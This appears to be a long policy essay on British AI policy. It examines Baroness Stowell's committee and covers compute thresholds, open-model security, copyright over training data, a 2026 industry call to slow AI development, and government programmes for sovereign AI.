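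| Model | Operations | Over the EU line? | Over California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical model, 1 trillion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, if it cost over $100 million |

Meta can afford to comply, but the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could also reach much smaller companies. Llama 3.1 took about 31 million hours of chip time, and at the same rate 10²⁵ operations would take roughly eight million. At $2 an hour that costs about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. The price will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will catch more firms each year. The cost condition in California's bill would have guarded against this. The bill would also have covered a start-up that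 adapted another developer's large model, but only if the adaptation was very large and cost more than $10 million.

California's bill therefore fits Stowell's principle better than the EU's law does. She did not endorse the bill, and told peers that it had worried companies from big tech to small start-ups. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a serious objection to any test based on size, including hers. The committee had recognised this problem and thought that a model's capability was probably the most important measure, though also the hardest to use.

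### Open models and the security objection

Google DeepMind gave the committee the main argument against open models. Once a developer releases one, anybody can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. This had already happened on a small scale after Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto the message board 4chan. Users reportedly turned it into hate speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded attempts to take them down. Google has an interest in this argument because it sells closed models, but the point about recall is correct.

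The committee thought a ban on open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective, and noted that spies, hackers or angry employees could steal a closed model too. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to find ways to track released models and to review whether some were too dangerous to publish in full. It sought protection for "low-risk" open providers. Stowell usually left out that qualification when she defended open-source AI, and in 2025 she wrote that openness makes networks *more* secure. That is often true of ordinary software, where outsiders find and fix bugs, but it is much less clear for a model that gives dangerous help to whoever downloads it.

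The committee predicted that open models would spread but would probably not overtake the best closed ones within three years. So far it has been right. In late 2026 the strongest open models are Chinese and trail the closed leaders by some months. Mistral, a French company, released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026), Amazon's new open model passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent.

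This helps small firms that build products on other people's models more than those that want to train their own, because the companies releasing the best open models are large or very well funded. Stowell tended to speak of open developers and small developers as one group, although Amazon is an open developer and not a small one.

### Why copyright could not wait

Stowell usually advised ministers not to rush into regulation. She made an exception for copyright, saying in March 2024 that there was "a clear case for government action now".

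A developer typically trains an LLM by using software to copy text from websites, breaking the text into tokens and adjusting the model's parameters to predict them. The finished model contains statistical patterns but not necessarily the works themselves. British law lets researchers copy works for this kind of analysis without a licence only if the research is non-commercial. Publishers told the committee that commercial developers were therefore breaking the law when they collected and stored text. Microsoft replied that copyright does not protect ideas, and that anyone may read and learn from a work they can lawfully access.

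The committee doubted that the courts would settle the copyright dispute in time. Rob Sherman of Meta expected cases to take "a decade or more", and by then the disputed practices would be normal. Delay favours firms that have already used copyrighted material. Stowell's argument about copyright therefore came closest to von Thun's other fear, that large companies would benefit from weak rules.

Donelan wrote on 17 April 2024 about university research funding, and Stowell replied that the letter had not properly answered the committee's question about a funding gap at leading institutions. In her letter of 2 May, Stowell was much more critical on copyright, calling the government's record "inadequate and deteriorating" and contrasting the money given to the AI Safety Institute with a failed series of roundtables on copyright. Ministers had said they did not want to prejudice court cases.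 She answered that they could say they intended to clarify the law without commenting on any case, and that their inaction amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices".

Stowell had the stronger argument in this exchange. In her reply of 16 May, Donelan accepted that the law might need clarifying and promised more transparency for rightsholders, but she gave no date and proposed no bill. Six days later the Prime Minister called a general election.

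Labour came into office favouring an opt-out, under which developers could use any work they could lawfully access unless its owner objected. Stowell did not reject the idea outright, but she wanted owners to be able to check whether developers had respected their objections, and "meaningful sanctions" if they had not. Brooks said that Stability AI had already received about 165 million requests to exclude images, but an artist had no independent way to confirm that the company had complied. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, said that publishers could not always tell whether a crawler was collecting text for AI training or for a search engine, so they might lose readers by blocking it.

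In late January 2025, days before leaving the chair, Stowell, in *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, promised to vote for Baroness Kidron's amendments on transparency and enforcement, which she said would work with either an opt-in or an opt-out. She praised the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan except for its recommendation to follow the EU's opt-out, which she considered flawed. Richard Mollet of the information company RELX had told her committee that the EU system "operates tolerably well".

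Stowell linked copyright to competition in *The copyright battle is only part of the AI war*, her article for The Spectator that March. She argued that weak copyright would mainly benefit American big tech, and that Britain should build a licensing market with favourable terms for "little tech". Andreessen Horowitz had used the same phrase in the title of a manifesto the previous July. Stowell also believed that President Trump and Vice-President Vance were determined to give new entrants a fair chance, and wanted Britain to align with them.

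Her aims on competition and copyright conflict more than she admits in the article. A licence fee is a barrier to entry, just as a safety test is, and companies with billions can pay it most easily. Stability AI, her ally on competition, told the committee that compulsory licensing would "stifle AI development". Stowell proposed cheaper access for small firms, which could work for datasets that public bodies own. It is harder to see why a newspaper would offer a start-up a discount unless the government paid the difference.

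Goldstein and Salib argue that AI companies no longer compete to gather the most training data, and instead build virtual environments in which models learn by doing. If so, rightsholders have less bargaining power than Stowell assumed when she described models' "insatiable" appetite for new content. News would probably keep its value longest, because simulations cannot provide facts about recent events.

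The Commons removed the Lords' copyright amendments, and after a long standoff the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required only that ministers publish a report and an economic assessment. The courts have not settled the matter either. In November 2025 the High Court largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI, ruling that a model is not itself an infringing copy if it does not store copies of works. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The court decided the case on narrow grounds, as the committee had warned judges might.

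In March 2026 the government published its report and withdrew its preference for an opt-out, without choosing a replacement. No copyright legislation appears to have followed by December 2026. Stowell and her allies helped stop a policy they disliked, but she has not got the clear law she asked for in 2024.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

In 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories asked for rules that would slow their own work, a situation close to the one Stowell had warned about. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before laboratories use a much stronger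 model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Chatbot subscribers had already sued four AI companies for colluding, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Sacks accuses companies of using the state against their rivals, while the subscribers say the four companies agreed among themselves to hold back. The two complaints have conflicting policy implications, because if competition law forbids laboratories to slow down together, only legislation can slow them, and legislation makes regulatory capture possible.

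Stowell does not appear to have commented on either the plan or the lawsuit. Leading companies are warning of disaster and asking for rules, as the first step of her argument describes. Whether the last step follows depends on the details of those rules. Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier laboratories, so a start-up well below the frontier would escape the costs and might gain time to catch up. But a company trying to join the leaders would face those costs just as it became a threat to them. It would be sensible to estimate a rule's effect on competition before adopting it, as her committee recommended in 2024.

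Who supports the plan is not enough to prove Sacks right. The committee observed in 2024 that large technology companies had led many of the calls for safety testing, but still recommended compulsory tests.

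## Sovereign capability and the fear of falling behind

Stowell wanted competition between AI companies, and she wanted some of the competitors to be British. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that Britain might otherwise become "strategically dependent" on a small number of overseas technology firms. Politicians usually call the remedy sovereign capability, but they use the phrase for at least four different aims:

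1. Owning a model, with the right to change it or sell access to it.
2. Running a model on government machines, whoever made it.
3. Owning the compute that trains and runs models.
4. Keeping successful AI companies in British hands.

A policy can achieve one of these and miss the rest, as two examples show.

| Aim | Google DeepMind | Foreign open model on UK servers |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a model | No | No, though its licence may allow changes |
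| Running it on government machines | Only if Google agrees | Yes |
| Owning the compute | No | Yes, if the servers are British-owned |
| British ownership of the company | No | No |

Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind in London, has belonged to an American company, Google, since 2014. It provides skilled jobs in Britain, and its researchers may later join a start-up or the AI Safety Institute. A foreign open model brings no such jobs but gives its users more control. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, any British department that relied on them would have had to find a replacement. A department with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it, although it would still have depended on a foreign developer for the next version. British-owned compute also relies on foreign parts. Isambard-AI, the public AI supercomputer in Bristol,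 runs on more than 5,500 Nvidia processors.

### Three options for a government model

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee considered three ways for the government to acquire its own LLM. Buying a commercial model off the shelf would be quick and cheap, but officials would have little oversight of its safeguards, biases or data handling, and would still depend on the supplier. Building one from scratch would give them the most control but require expensive, risky research of a kind that government does badly. The committee cited the National Audit Office's past criticism of in-house digital projects.

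The committee preferred that the government commission a model from an outside developer. The government would set the safety and ethical standards, the developer would supply the software and expertise, and the finished model would run on secure government machines under licence. Departments could then adapt smaller versions to their own work. Members thought it was too early to use any LLM in the legal system or critical infrastructure.

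The preferred option achieves the second aim but only part of the first, because a licence to run a model does not confer ownership of it. The developer could be foreign. The committee did not consider adapting an existing open model as a separate option.

It took its cost estimates from the research group Epoch, which estimated that the infrastructure for an LLM would cost $300 million to $600 million and that renting enough cloud computing to train one would cost $40 million to $100 million. The table roughly updates the rental estimate for the three training runs discussed earlier, assuming that each used as many chip hours per operation as Llama 3.1 and that a chip hour costs $2.

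| Model | Chip hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 31 million | $62 million |
| Hypothetical model, 1 trillion parameters | 196 million | $390 million |

These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. Even so, the committee's budget would now pay for something like Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 and anyone can download. A model of the largest size in the table would cost about four times the top of the committee's range. Infrastructure has also become more expensive, at least for a state that wants a leading supercomputer. Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) reported that the government's AI Hardware Plan set aside £750 million, or about $1 billion, for a national AI supercomputer. That machine would serve many users,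 so its cost is only loosely comparable to that of a single LLM.

The committee expected cheaper models to become more capable, and they have. This weakens the case for commissioning a general-purpose model, because a department can now download a strong one and pay only to adapt and run it. The case is better for a specialised model trained on data that nobody else has.

### What Stowell argued for herself

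As chair, Stowell showed some interest in a government LLM. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, she asked Viscount Camrose when he might be able to decide on one. He replied that it depended on what new models could do and whether companies offered the same thing on good terms.

Baroness Stowell did not campaign for a sovereign model, and she did not mention one in her opening speech in the November 2024 debate. Baroness Wheatcroft, another committee member, asked the minister for fresh thinking on the subject. Lord Knight, who joined the committee after the report, wondered whether Britain had "already missed the boat" on frontier LLMs and might do better to build on models developed by others.

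Stowell spoke instead about compute, academic research, university spin-outs and helping companies to grow. On a visit to UCL Business, the committee had heard of a sharp drop in funded places for AI doctorates, which David Barber, who directs UCL's AI centre, called "alarming". Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult suggested trying to keep ownership of companies in Britain even if they expanded in the United States. In its April 2024 reply to Stowell, the government conceded that public money would pay for fewer doctoral students than before, and hoped that private sponsors would make up the difference. It had already accepted every recommendation of an independent review of spin-outs.

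### Lord Tarassenko's health models

Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer and a director of the health technology company Oxehealth, made the most detailed proposal in the debate. According to Hansard, he argued that the National Health Service (NHS) holds the most comprehensive large healthcare dataset in the world, because 98 per cent of Britain's 67 million people get most of their care from the NHS. He wanted the country to treat those records as a sovereign asset and train a group of medium-sized models on them.

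The models would learn from scans, laboratory tests, pathology images, discharge summaries and records of how patients fared, all with identifying details removed. They would also learn from medical textbooks and research papers. Linking the records matters because a model trained on both a tissue sample and a scan from the same patient can learn what a disease looks like on the scan. His example was DrugGPT, a system then in development, which would suggest a diagnosis, a drug and a dose to a family doctor and warn of interactions with the patient's other medicines, but leave the decision to the doctor.

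NHS staff would use the models for free, while academics and companies would pay on a sliding scale. The income would support the laboratory and the teams that prepare the data, and any surplus would go to hospitals and surgeries in proportion to the records they contributed. Tarassenko expected the scheme to fund itself within five years.

The main strength of Tarassenko's plan is that it starts from NHS data, which Britain has and American companies lack. But he gave no figure for the initial investment and no estimate of demand, so peers could not test his five-year forecast. Detailed medical records can also identify a person even with the name removed, and a model can memorise parts of its training data. Tarassenko objected to dependence on closed models such as GPT-4, so a cheaper version of his plan could adapt a foreign open model to NHS data.

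Lord Vallance called the opportunity to build models on trusted British data "crucial" but did not promise to fund any. Stowell said in closing that the proposal "sounded interesting" and that she would study it again. The Stack separately reported a broader call by Tarassenko for a sovereign LLM for Whitehall.

### Industry and international influence

Stowell said that safety work alone would not give Britain the "commercial heft" to shape international norms, repeating the committee's view. The committee had quoted the Royal Academy of Engineering's warning that a country slow to develop LLMs would probably "lose influence in international conversations on standards and regulatory practices". People who build advanced models know most about how to test them, so they tend to write the standards. A government with no such people at home has fewer experts to send to negotiations and little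 power over companies based elsewhere.

The 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park is a counterexample. Britain had no domestically owned company at the frontier, yet it brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU to sign a declaration. The AI Safety Institute then gained early access to leading companies' models and helped the US set up an international network of similar institutes. Ministers achieved this with diplomacy and public-sector expertise, the kind of safety work Stowell thought insufficient.

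Her argument is stronger if influence means the power to make a company do something. The Bletchley declaration was not binding, and the companies gave the Institute access voluntarily. In June 2026 the US government could force Anthropic to withdraw its models, while a peer in London asked whether ministers had spoken to the company. The EU has more power than Britain over foreign developers, but that power comes from the size of its market, which a British AI industry would not reproduce.

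It is also doubtful that public spending could buy enough computing power. Microsoft alone planned to invest £2.5 billion in British data centres over three years, while the government's compute commitments for 2023 came to about £1.5 billion. The committee admitted that the government would struggle to keep pace. Microsoft's investment would put more computers in Britain, but the company would own them.

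### Edinburgh and the French comparison

In November 2024 Stowell complained to peers that Labour had cancelled the exascale supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, which she said "sends the wrong message about the UK's ambition". An exascale machine performs at least a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. Scientists mostly use these machines to simulate physical systems, such as the weather or the airflow around a wing, which requires very precise arithmetic. Training an LLM takes an enormous number of less precise calculations, so engineers configure machines differently for it.

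Vallance relied on that difference in his reply. He said AI compute mattered more to the debate, and that new clusters in Bristol and Cambridge would expand British capacity thirtyfold once fully running in 2025. Stowell accepted the difference, according to Hansard, but said that cancelling a project people saw as a sign of national ambition still sent "a rather confusing and mixed message".

Vallance was right about the technology, but his answer was incomplete. In August 2024 Labour had shelved both £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource, the public computing service built for AI. Stowell would have had a stronger case if she had raised the £500 million, because it could not have been dismissed as money for the wrong kind of computing.

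She also told peers that the French government had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60 per cent more than Britain. This implies British spending of about €4.5 billion, or roughly £3.8 billion. Her figure is plausible, since the previous government had claimed just over £3.5 billion since 2014, although the periods differ. The British total included computing projects that Labour then shelved, so the gap may have been wider than she said, unless the French total also includes promised spending that never happened.

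But spending does not measure results. Vallance said Britain ranked third in the world for top AI talent, number of AI start-ups and inward AI investment. France has Mistral, but it has raised most of its money from private investors.

### Policy since 2024

The UK Government initially decided against a sovereign model. In its May 2024 response, ministers said the market was immature and that developing such a model was "not suitable, and indeed may not be feasible" at that stage. They preferred to improve open models for government use and keep the question under review.

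Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 moved closer to what Stowell wanted. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who wrote it for the government, recommended expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating a unit to give Britain a stake in leading AI companies. In June 2025 ministers also reversed their decision on Edinburgh and announced that the university would host the next national supercomputer.

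The reversal has not made up the lost time. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, opened bidding for the machine only at the end of July 2026. It expects to name a supplier in early 2027 and plans to start the service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026). The existing national machine, ARCHER2, was due to close in November 2026, leaving a gap of more than a year that EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called inexplicable. The new machine will rely on graphics processors, which are also used to train AI models, so the division between scientific and AI computing will matter less than it did in Vallance's reply. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that the building's frame was completed in September.

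Meanwhile the committee had looked at why AI and creative technology companies struggle to grow in Britain. UK Parliament's *Scaling up* (2025) gives the inquiry's start date as 4 September 2024, two months before Stowell told peers it would examine Britain's lack of ambition. The government responded to the report on 3 April 2025, and the inquiry closed on 13 June, the day she opened the Lords debate on it.

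Ministers have since put most of their sovereignty policy into a venture fund. The unit that Clifford proposed began its investment phase in April 2026, with a budget of "up to £500 million" (TechRound, 2026). The fund is part of a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum computing, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* says the fund invests £1 million to £10 million at a time and offers up to a million hours of processor time, which the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says will come from Isambard-AI. The fund has also offered grants for AI datasets and automated laboratories (International Trade Administration, *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant*, 2026).

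A million hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a week. It is enough to train a model slightly larger than Llama 2, but only about 3 per cent of what Llama 3.1 needed. That could be very useful to a company working on proteins or materials, though it would not produce a British rival to the leading general-purpose models.

The investments also show how hard it is to keep companies British-owned. In November 2026 the fund backed Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol, in a round worth more than £500 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Fractile raised as much in that round as the fund's entire budget. The round valued Fractile at over £5 billion, so the fund's usual maximum of £10 million would buy less than 0.2 per cent of it. Other investors included CapitalG, which belongs to Google's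 parent company. Twelve days later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) announced an investment in Agon, a defence AI company.

Ministers still avoid saying which kind of sovereignty they want. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for a definition, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, called the subject "complex and multifaceted" and listed programmes. The government does not appear to have commissioned a general-purpose model of its own by December 2026. The Lords committee, now under Baroness Keeley, called for sovereign AI models again in a later report on copyright. Wiggin's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* lists this among the report's five main recommendations and found no major policy announcement in the government's reply.

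### Whether she changed the policy

Policy has moved towards Stowell's position on compute and support for growing companies, but there is little evidence that she or the report caused the change. Tony Blair and William Hague called for a sovereign capability in February 2023, a year before the report, and the government's own AI Council made a similar case that April. Labour commissioned Clifford's plan in July 2024, four months before Stowell opened the Lords debate. Three other Conservative peers and Baroness Wheatcroft, who sits without a party, also criticised the Edinburgh decision in that debate. The announcements about the supercomputer and the fund's investments credit neither Stowell nor the committee. The timing suggests at most that she added to pressure from others.

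The venture fund is also hard to reconcile with her principles. In November 2024 she told peers that "no Government should pick winners", but the fund gives money and public computing time to some start-ups and not to their rivals. Narayan's letter comes closer to something she had asked for. She had objected when Labour's technology secretary proposed treating large technology companies like nation states, and Narayan wrote that Britain does not regard them as sovereign states. However, he was answering Onwurah, 17 months after Stowell had raised the issue.

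Stowell credited the committee with smaller changes. She told peers that the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions for a register of AI risks, and she welcomed DSIT's decision to publish senior figures' conflicts of interest.
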